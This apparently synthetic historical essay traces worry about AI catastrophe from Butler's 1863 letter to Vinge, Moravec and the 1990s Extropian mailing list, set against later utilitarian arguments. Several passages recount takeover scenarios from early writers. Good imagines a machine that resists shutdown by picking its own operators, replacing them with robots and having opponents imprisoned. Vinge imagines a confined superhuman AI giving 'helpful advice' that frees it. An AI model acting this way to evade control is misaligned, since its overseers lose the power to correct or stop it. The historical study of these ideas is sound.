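# How Concern about AI Catastrophe Began before Effective Altruism

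## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Concern about AI catastrophe is the worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. By November 2023 the worry had reached heads of government, and the United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The worry itself is much older. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, has an entry for June 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler raised the possibility that intelligent machines would supplant humans as the dominant form of life. People now often associate the worry with effective altruism, a movement that took its name around 2011 and uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

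Some critics infer that the worry grew out of the movement's moral philosophy. The bluntest version is that people fear AI catastrophe because of a utilitarian calculation, in which they multiply a small chance of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and the result outweighs every other problem. Published versions are usually more careful. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) says that "AI doomsayers" frequently buttress their claims with effective altruism and with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* (2023), an AFP report in The Star, credits longtermism with helping to frame the debate around extinction. It quotes Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, on the danger of joining a utopian vision to a "utilitarian mode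 of moral thinking". These are weaker claims than saying that the philosophy started the fear, and neither piece says when the fear began.

The rival claim is that the worry began with survival, forecasting and futurism, and acquired its consequentialist justification later. Crary (2026), a severe critic of effective altruism, gives one version in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. She starts with the transhumanists, who want technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind, and with the email list that one transhumanist group, the Extropians, ran in the 1990s. By her account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom joined that list as a graduate student, coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and published a utilitarian case for reducing such risks in 2003. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, is harsher. She calls the movement a Trojan horse for transhumanism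 and argues that its leaders strategically recast transhumanist optimism as talk of safety.

So critics who are hostile to effective altruism can still tell different histories. Crary and Gleiberman are also tracing an ideology, much of which was hope for superintelligent machines. That is a broader subject than where the fear of AI catastrophe came from.

### The moral terms

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes. It leaves open what makes an outcome good. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that evaluates outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing, counting each person equally. AI Frontiers' essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks utilitarians inside AI companies, but it adequately describes the most common version, total utilitarianism, in which the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of positive experiences minus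 negative ones, with no special weight for one's own family or species.

Aggregation means adding up the gains and losses of different people into a single total, which allows the size of a population to decide a moral question. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future, which most plausibly comes from the number of individuals who might exist in it.

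A separate dispute is whether those possible individuals belong in the total. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) sketches the total view, on which creating a person who has fifty happy years is just as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone already alive. On a person-affecting view, by contrast, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist anyway, matter morally. Lewis notes that this view has different versions. If only people alive now count, a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms nobody, which most people find hard to accept. Counting people who will exist anyway avoids that conclusion, but Carl Shulman objected in a reply to Lewis that small changes today alter which people are conceived later, so hardly any particular future person will exist "anyway".

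Expected value belongs to a different subject, the theory of choice under uncertainty. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The calculation does not determine what to value, so a gambler who cares only about his own winnings can follow it perfectly.

A calculation about superintelligence shows the same thing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens expected remaining life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is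 below roughly 97 per cent. An egoist of average age could run this calculation for himself without adding anyone else's wellbeing to his own. The 97 per cent figure does not settle what to do, because the model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety work reduce the danger over time, delay is often the better choice. He adds in the preface that an all-things-considered judgement would have to include factors he leaves out.

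The phrase has another use that can mislead a reader of the early texts. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), writers on AI risk in the 2000s began to model advanced systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. This is an assumption about how a machine would behave, so frequent references to expected utility in a text may tell us nothing about its author's ethics.

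### One calculation with two totals

Suppose a policy would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.001, say from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count, the policy saves 8 billion × 0.001, or 8 million, expected lives. Now suppose we also count 10^16 future people who would never live if humanity died out. The policy then saves ten trillion expected lives, more than a million times as many, solely because more people count.

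Bostrom gave the 10^16 figure and presented it as conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run as software. Other philosophers dispute it. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes the passage at the start of a series on how such estimates became inflated.

Eight million lives is an alarming number even without counting future generations. Counting them matters most when the probability is tiny. If the policy lowered the risk by only one in a hundred million, it would save 80 expected lives among people alive today, perhaps fewer than the same money would save elsewhere. With future people included, it would still save a hundred million. The suspicion that the concern is a product of the arithmetic therefore has most force against someone who thinks the danger very improbable, and much less against someone who puts it at one in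 ten.

Lewis estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction. He counted only the 7.6 billion people then alive and assumed that each would lose an average of 32.5 years of life if humanity went extinct. He set the risk for the century at 1 per cent and supposed that spending a billion dollars a year would reduce it by a hundredth of its size. His mean estimate was $9,200, which is more expensive than the best global health programmes but cheaper than extra health care spending in rich countries. Lewis concluded that reducing the risk was a good use of money for somebody who ignores future people, though probably not the best one.

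A commenter on his post was gloomier, assuming a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within fifty years and that a billion dollars would cut that risk by a hundredth of its size. This again lowers the overall chance of extinction by one in a thousand and saves an expected 8 million lives, at $125 each, compared with $3,000 to $7,000 or more for a leading malaria charity. Neither of them had good evidence for how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk. Their ethics were nearly the same, and they reached different answers because their forecasts differed.

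### Four kinds of reason

People who have warned about intelligent machines have offered four kinds of reason for caring, often more than one at a time.

The simplest reason people worry about AI catastrophe is fear for their own lives, or the lives of people they love. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström writes at 58 about his chances of reaching 65 rather than dying in an AI apocalypse.

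Another concern is the survival of humanity itself, valued beyond the worth of the lives in it. *Existential risk for non-consequentialists* cites the philosopher Michael Sandel, who holds that extinction would break a chain of generations and end traditions in science, art and religion that are valuable in themselves.

Many writers make forecasts about technology. In a 1960s paper that Burden et al. quote, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that if a machine were smarter than any human, it could design even better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind.

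The remaining kind adds up lives, as in Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

A forecast differs in type from the other three because it is a belief about what will happen, which gives people a reason to act only when combined with something they care about. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both predicted machines of greater than human intelligence, but Vinge wrote of the possible "physical extinction of the human race", while Kurzweil looked forward to the arrival of such machines, which he dated to 2045. Forecasts still need their own category because many of the early texts predict an outcome without saying why readers should care about it.

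Sorting statements of concern by the reasoning behind them sometimes takes judgement. In 2023 a Twitter user asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and is one of the best-known voices on AI risk, how many people could die to prevent a hostile superintelligence. According to the AFP report in The Star, he replied that there need only be enough survivors for "a viable reproductive population", since that would leave a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the message. A utilitarian concerned with trillions of future lives might have written it, but so might someone who doesn't count lives at all and simply wants the species to survive.

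### Three separate questions

Debates about the origin of the concern tend to mix three questions: which reasons appeared in print first, what motivated the people involved, and whether the argument for concern needs utilitarian premises. Dated documents can answer the first. The second depends on biographical evidence, which is much weaker. The third is a question of logic, so historical evidence can't settle it.

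In *The TESCREAL Bungle*, Ozy Brennan makes a related point against Torres, who groups transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several neighbouring movements under one acronym. Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that insiders take for granted, but distinguishes the premises behind a conversation from the beliefs of each person in it. An effective altruist may well accept the arguments for worrying about AI while rejecting transhumanism.

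On the logical question, the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that "you and everyone you know might die" is a compelling problem without any controversial philosophy. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that utilitarianism alone does not support delay. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end all future wellbeing, but AIs that displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, and an impartial utilitarian would have to count the wellbeing in it. The essay concludes that the case for delay rests on a preference for the human species. One commenter objected that it offers no evidence that an AI civilisation would have comparable value, and the author replied that nobody has evidence for the opposite either. AI Frontiers uses the same reasoning to criticise utilitarians,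 arguing that they might accept human extinction for the sake of blissful machines.

If this is right, a utilitarian needs a further premise, about the value of the machines' lives or the suffering they might cause, to see AI catastrophe as the worst outcome. It takes very little moral theory to think the danger is serious, but it is much harder to rank it above every other problem, even when it is unlikely, without counting the value of future people's lives.

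Doubts about the forecast of AI catastrophe can also weaken the case for longtermism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that longtermists increasingly defend their view by pointing to existential risks, and that many name AI as the leading one this century.

These distinctions determine what evidence would support each claim. If utilitarian arithmetic produced the fear, calculations that add up future lives should appear in print before or alongside the first serious warnings about machines, and the people who gave those warnings should have encountered the calculations first. If the arithmetic was a later justification, there should be warnings based only on concern for survival or on a forecast, followed by calculations, ideally from some of the same writers. The answer could also be mixed, since the fear might have come before the arithmetic and still owe most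 of its later money and recruits to it.

### The limits of the evidence

Public statements may not reveal motives, because people choose reasons to suit their audience. Alexander says openly that he does this. He thinks philosophers who are really motivated by longtermism should say so, but he prefers to talk about existential risk when he addresses anyone else. A text written for the public can therefore appeal to survival even if its author cares more about something else. A title that reads like a personal confession can also be chosen for effect. The pseudonymous AISafetyIsNotLongtermist explained in the comments on *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* that the title was an "emotionally visceral" way of making a point forcefully about people alive today.

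Much of the discussion in the 1990s took place on mailing lists whose archives are incomplete. A surviving message proves that somebody had made an argument by a certain date, but someone else may have made it earlier in a message that is now lost, so "first" can only mean the first known. *Timeline of AI safety* aims to be comprehensive about fiction and scientific speculation before 2000 and is more selective afterwards, so a count of its entries per decade would reflect that choice as much as the history.

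Later accounts also get dates wrong, which matters in a dispute about what came first. Crary writes that Yudkowsky started two rationalist blogs in the early 2000s. According to the chronology, the economist Robin Hanson started the earlier one, *Overcoming Bias*, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky was a contributor whose posts were later used to start *LessWrong*. The chronology is safer to rely on because it is more specific, and it places both blogs after Bostrom's 2003 utilitarian paper.

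Finally, memoirs are written with hindsight. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* is an early participant's year-by-year recollection. It is useful for establishing who was where, but the author wrote it to rebut the charge that its title denies. People also revise their opinions of their younger selves. Burden et al. report that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, and they could not establish exactly when the Singularity Institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. When a recollection and a document from the time disagree about what somebody argued, the document is better evidence, though both may be poor evidence of why they argued it.

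## Warnings from writers and scientists, 1863 to 1993

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, published a letter in the newspaper *The Press* titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". It applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that people keep the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Inventors were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that humans would in time become the inferior race.

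Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, not to wipe them out. He thought machines would treat people kindly because they would still need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, and that people would probably be better off than in their wild state. He nevertheless called for war to the death, in which every "well-wisher of his species" should destroy every machine. If that was already impossible, he wrote, our servitude had begun. His stated reason for the war was the standing of the species, and he wanted humans to keep control of their future even if kind masters would make them more comfortable. Much of the letter is comic, including a passage on courtship between steam engines, so it is weak evidence that Butler was afraid.

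Butler later included the piece in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots grow more powerful and intelligent and kill every human but one. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger, also lists Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in everything people do and lobotomise anyone who resists. Čapek and Williamson left their audiences to work out why these outcomes would be bad.

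### Turing, 1951

Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the basic principles of computation, turned Butler's idea into a forecast about real computers. He gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing thought machines that could learn would probably soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He said that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*.

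Turing did not say in that passage whether control by machines would be bad. He came closer in another warning from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly ...". He called this a new danger that could give us anxiety. Like Butler, he was worried here about humanity's rank, and that worry would remain even if nobody died.

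### Wiener, 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always remain subject to its makers.

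Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that learned. A simple program gives fixed weights to features of the board, such as pieces lost or gained, and chooses the move with the highest score. A learning program stops from time to time to examine past games and work out which weights would have best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame. Wiener claimed only that its makers no longer fully controlled how it played.

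Wiener then identified two problems that are dangerous in combination, the first of which is speed. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are, and an operator who understands a machine's plan only after the machine has carried it out can't correct it. People may be able to switch a machine off but lack the information to know when they should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients have sound muscles but fall over because they can't sense where their limbs are.

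Wiener also warned that people might give a machine the wrong purpose. He described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants wishes literally. A father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if we cannot intervene once a machine has started, we had better be quite sure that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

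His most serious case was nuclear war. He thought people would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine couldn't be trained on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to be trained on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

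Wiener cared here about the survival of a nation and, by implication, of everybody. Unlike most later arguments, his doesn't need a machine more intelligent than people, and it gives no probability for any of these disasters. He thought the brain would stay superior at some level for a long time. But he also thought Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved, because people wanted them to be both intelligent and obedient, and he believed that complete intelligence and complete subservience could not go together.

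### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, where the British broke German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good 1959), part of an argument he developed over several years, he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

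In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might build a highly intelligent machine. He thought the hard part would be building one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if the first two were American and Russian, the machines would hold a summit and decide to merge.

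The famous version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
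4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The second step follows almost directly from the definition, so a sceptic has to dispute either the assumption that anyone could build the first ultraintelligent machine or the move to an explosion. Good addressed the first objection in a reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to make people by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

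Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the last. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into four years. If each design instead takes twice as long as the last, ten generations take 2,046 years and there is no explosion. Good's definition is consistent with both cases. In 1962 he had considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and judged it "odds on" that there was none.

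In his condition about docility, Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it, which would work only if it were already cooperative enough to give honest advice. Writers often leave this condition out, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) quotes the passage without it.

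Barrat thinks that people also neglect the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was therefore arguing for haste. Barrat believes that Good was thinking of the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and that he had learned from the wartime code-breaking machines that a machine could save the world. The paper's timing fits a fear of nuclear war. According to an acknowledgement that flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks that began in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Good and Wiener both wanted humanity to survive, but they differed in their forecasts of what such machines would do for people.

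### Good's 1970 paper and his reversal

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought people would build such a machine within a few decades, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980. Nobody seems to have taken up the proposal at the time.

Muehlhauser quotes the paper at length, including Good's answer to people who thought they could always switch off the power. Good argued that the machine could recommend its own operators and choose older, well-paid men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed, and later imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

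The paper also contains the clearest signs before 1993 of the reasoning that people now associate with effective altruism. Good argued that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the repercussions, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too soon to think about them. This is expected value reasoning, which would have come naturally to a Bayesian statistician, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But the small chance he described was of the machine arriving soon, and he thought it likely to arrive within a few decades. He did not put a number on the stakes, and he was thinking of how a new technology would affect the society around him. His argument doesn't depend on counting people who have yet to be born.

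A second passage goes further towards utilitarianism. Good imagined that machines had taken over and humans had become extinct. If the machines were not conscious, their society would carry on in complex ways but would be pointless, because nobody would be there to be interested. He thought that a human society in which most people live in misery and a few in luxury had negative utility, while the utility of a "zombie society" would be zero, "and hence preferable". Good was ranking outcomes by total wellbeing more than thirty years before Bostrom's utilitarian paper of 2003. His comparison makes extinction look less terrible because he set it against the worst human societies. By the same measure, losing a happy society would be a disaster, but he did not use this reasoning to explain why people should take precautions.

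Good's last recorded view was much darker. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend, later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good said he had written the opening sentence about survival during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

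The quotation is specific and Barrat explains how he obtained it, but it rests on his transcription of one private document. Gray repeats the lines in a review of Barrat's book, so he is not an independent source. He adds that Good expected machines to amend their own programming and weaken any rules that kept them friendly, but the lines Barrat printed do not include this. Good's reversal was also less complete than it sounds, because he had named extermination as a possible result in 1959 and spent part of the 1970 paper on safeguards. He was concerned about human survival throughout, and changed only his estimate of which result was likely.

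### The argument from competition

International competition, the reason Good gave in 1998, was by then an old theme. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argued that a nation that restricted the data its superhuman machine received would make the machine worse at deciding policy, while a nation that did not would surrender control to it. He thought somebody would build such a machine, since any country led by one would come to dominate the others, and that eventually a single central authority would rule the Earth. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, the American and Soviet superpowers race to build such computers, and one of the computers takes over the planet.

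In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec granted that intelligent machines threatened human existence but still argued for rushing towards them. Sooner or later, he wrote, a deadly virus would evolve or an asteroid would strike. A larger and more competent culture would have a better chance of coping, and one that grew fast enough would have some chance of surviving forever. Like Good in 1965, Moravec treated survival as the reason for speed, though he was considering a far longer future. He wanted to preserve a culture and did not add up the lives of the people in it.

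### Vinge, 1993

Besides writing science fiction, Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University. Vinge's 1993 paper, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, was his contribution to a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. Humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, he predicted, and the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways in which it could happen:

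- engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- links between computers and people might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

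Vinge called the event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He argued that humans solve problems much faster than natural selection does because they can imagine the results of actions without having to try each one. Minds that could do this far faster would be as different from us as we are from other animals, and they would build more intelligent successors on a shorter and shorter timescale. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of this runaway process but avoided its most disturbing consequence, that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

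Vinge took seriously the possibility that none of this would happen. Some philosophers and physicists denied that machines could think. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differed. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted that hardware would match it in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons had much more computing power than people generally believed, which could mean 1992 computers were ten orders of magnitude short. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. Good's third step is most vulnerable to this possibility.

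Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, nobody could prevent it, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first.

Vinge also rejected the hope of keeping a superhuman machine locked up, which the engineer Eric Drexler had defended. He compared the machine to a person confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of their time. After some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make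 it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. Cade had applied the same reasoning to restrictions on data.

Vinge wrote that the result could be "pretty bad". He considered physical extinction possible, but not necessarily the most frightening outcome. He pointed to how humans treat animals, and imagined superhuman beings keeping minds of roughly human intelligence as components, so single-minded that a person like them would be considered mad. In the best case, he thought, humans would become their own successors, those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, and people might live as long as the universe lasted. Because he regarded the event as unavoidable, he thought the useful question was how to set its starting conditions. He hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but admitted that he had not found clear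 evidence that it would be.

Vinge's forecast made him worry about human survival. In his paper's abstract, he asked whether people could guide events "so that we may survive". He also showed some personal unease, admitting that he would sometimes have preferred to view these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He did not multiply the probability of extinction by how bad it would be. He even doubted that ordinary ideas of good and evil would apply after the Singularity, because they assume separate and unchanging minds. Adding up separate people's wellbeing relies on the same assumption. His ideas reached later advocates directly, as transhumanists debated them in 1998 and Yudkowsky took the concept of the Singularity from him.

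### What the early warnings leave out

In the passages discussed here, none of these writers argued that AI catastrophe matters because of the number of future people it would prevent from living. Moravec and Vinge did think about a very long future, but Moravec cared whether a culture would last, and Vinge wondered what would become of a mind that lived for thousands of years. Good weighed small chances against large consequences and used a scale of total utility in the same paper. A calculation based on the number of future lives requires both, but he used them for different purposes.

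Muehlhauser's timeline is a good place to look for an exception, because he was searching for significant new arguments about the danger up to 1993, and an argument from future generations would have counted as one. The timeline is much less useful for judging how common the worry was. A commenter accused him of cherry-picking by leaving out the many qualified people who were sceptical. Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993, and the commenter replied that nobody writes refutations of an idea before it becomes popular. If that is right, the lack of published criticism is weak evidence of whether contemporaries found the warnings convincing, and most of them may have ignored the subject.

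## Transhumanists and the Extropians mailing list, 1986 to 1999

Vinge's paper found a ready audience among transhumanists, many of whom had started thinking about the future because they did not want to die. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, calls cryonics the movement's "catchment site". Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger, the American physics teacher who popularised the idea, began thinking about death and the power of science while in hospital recovering from wounds from the Second World War. His book *The Prospect of Immortality* came out in eleven languages and got him onto Johnny Carson's television show, but few people volunteered to be frozen. Those who took an interest included biologists, physicists, space enthusiasts, science fiction writers and computer scientists, and Farman argues that this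 small group became the core of the transhumanist movement.

Two other technologies appealed to the same people for the same reason. Nanotechnology, which to them meant building things molecule by molecule, might produce machines small enough to repair damaged cells. Mind uploading would copy the information in a person's brain into a computer, where the person would go on living. Ettinger had suggested in his first book that personal identity might outlast the body in a similar way. Anyone who believes uploading would work already accepts that a computer can have a mind, so transhumanists found it easy to believe that computers might one day think better than people.

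Max More, who grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, moved to the University of Southern California in 1988 to complete a doctorate and changed his name a year later. He and a man who called himself Tom Morrow launched a journal and an institute named after "extropy", which they meant as the opposite of entropy. The Extropians' mailing list started in 1991. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the members as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, most of them American. The Observer (1995) described the movement as a mixture of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, chaos theory, comic books, cryonics and nanotechnology, with a special handshake and a private vocabulary that included "cryocrastination", meaning putting off one's cryonics arrangements.

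Libertarian politics suited people who wanted to experiment on their own bodies and minds. According to Farman, transhumanists feared from the early years that social regulation and religion would hold technology back.

### Drexler's replicators

Extropians read *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler made the case for nanotechnology and warned that it could destroy life on Earth. He imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. One machine could make very little on its own, so the machines would first have to multiply. In his example, a machine takes a thousand seconds to copy itself, so the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and passes 68 billion. If the machines could feed on ordinary matter and nobody could stop them, they would keep doubling until they ran out of material, which might include every living thing.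 This outcome is usually called "grey goo".

This runaway process resembles Good's intelligence explosion, because each generation helps to produce the next. But grey goo requires only a self-copying machine and raw material, not intelligence. Drexler also worried about thinking machines, which he named in his book alongside replicators as a basic threat to people and to life on Earth. He gave a forecast and assumed that readers would want life to survive, so his argument did not depend on how many people might live in the future.

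Drexler later played down the first danger. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports on a paper in which he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe. He still thought runaway replicators were physically possible. By then, though, his readers had been familiar for almost two decades with the idea that a technology they wanted could also kill everybody.

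### Moravec's successors

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would match human intelligence within forty years. He expected AI to take over and looked forward to it, which shows that people can forecast a takeover without fearing it.

Moravec argued that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Genes once carried nearly all the information that one generation passed to the next. Humans added culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and which changes much faster than genes do. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but machines do more of the work every year. Once they no longer need people, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

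Moravec calmly forecast an AI catastrophe. He described a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and said that this was not oblivion. Butler had made a similar forecast in 1863, but he called for war on the machines because, unlike Moravec, he did not think of them as family.

The value of this future depends largely on whether the successors would be conscious. Moravec believed that machine awareness would develop into something comparable to human consciousness. If he was wrong, his postbiological world would be the zombie society that Good had called pointless in 1970. Even if he was right, readers who care about staying alive or about the human species in particular have little reason to feel consoled.

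Moravec wanted minds to leave biology behind. He complained that a person's genes usually survive death, while too much of what the person has learned is lost. The transhumanists shared this complaint, and More included Moravec's book next to Drexler's on his reading list.

### The Extropian Principles

In *The Extropian Principles*, More set out what the members had in common, and he revised the text as the movement grew. More (1992) called for an unlimited lifespan, "infinite existence" and a commitment to self-transformation, by which he meant moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement. The 1996 version, which he posted to the list when it moved to a new server, had five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. In it, he urged Extropians to examine any plausible means of conquering death, including uploading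 and "biostasis", which covers cryonics.

The ethics of the 1996 text are individualist. It rejects coercion even for the supposed "good of the whole", whereas a utilitarian must allow coercion whenever it produces the greatest total welfare. The reading list includes David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which tries to derive morality from bargains between self-interested people, but nothing by Bentham, Mill or Singer. Some members may still have been utilitarians, but a newcomer who learned the movement's values from its official statement would not have learned to judge outcomes by counting lives.

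More wrote little about danger in the same text. He wrote of Extropians that "profound technological innovation excites rather than frightens us", and listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that will transform life for the better. He scorned "doomsday predictions", though in that passage he was criticising environmentalists. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", provided that caution did not stifle progress. He also mentioned that "some of us" expected the Singularity.

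On 4 September 1998, More posted a new draft of the principles to the list and asked for criticism (More 1998, *Extropian Principles 3.0*). The resulting version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (1998) expanded the five principles to seven, changed "unlimited" lifespan to "indefinite" and dropped the Singularity from the passage that had mentioned it. More told members to concentrate on transforming themselves, not on trying to change others. He also warned that altering complex systems has unintended consequences, but he was writing about attempts to plan society, whereas Wiener had given much the same warning about machines in 1960.

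A person who takes an experimental drug risks mainly their own health, and the Extropians had a principled argument for leaving that choice to the individual. That argument doesn't extend to releasing a self-replicating machine or a superhuman AI, which puts everybody at risk, including people who never agreed to it. Drexler's book, which More recommended, had already described such a case.

### The list discusses the Singularity, September 1998

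The list discussed Vinge from 6 to 19 September, starting two days after More posted his draft. Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to limit the discussion to Vinge's own concept and analysis, and afterwards selected fifteen posts. In these, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued mostly about how fast change would come and whether people would be able to understand it.

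Vinge took part through messages that Hanson forwarded. He reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress which followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He did not insist on a sudden break. He distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the change is abrupt, from a soft one, and gave his bets in order, while calling it foolish to bet at all:

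1. a very hard takeoff, arising from large numbers of small programs distributed over networks;
2. no Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software;
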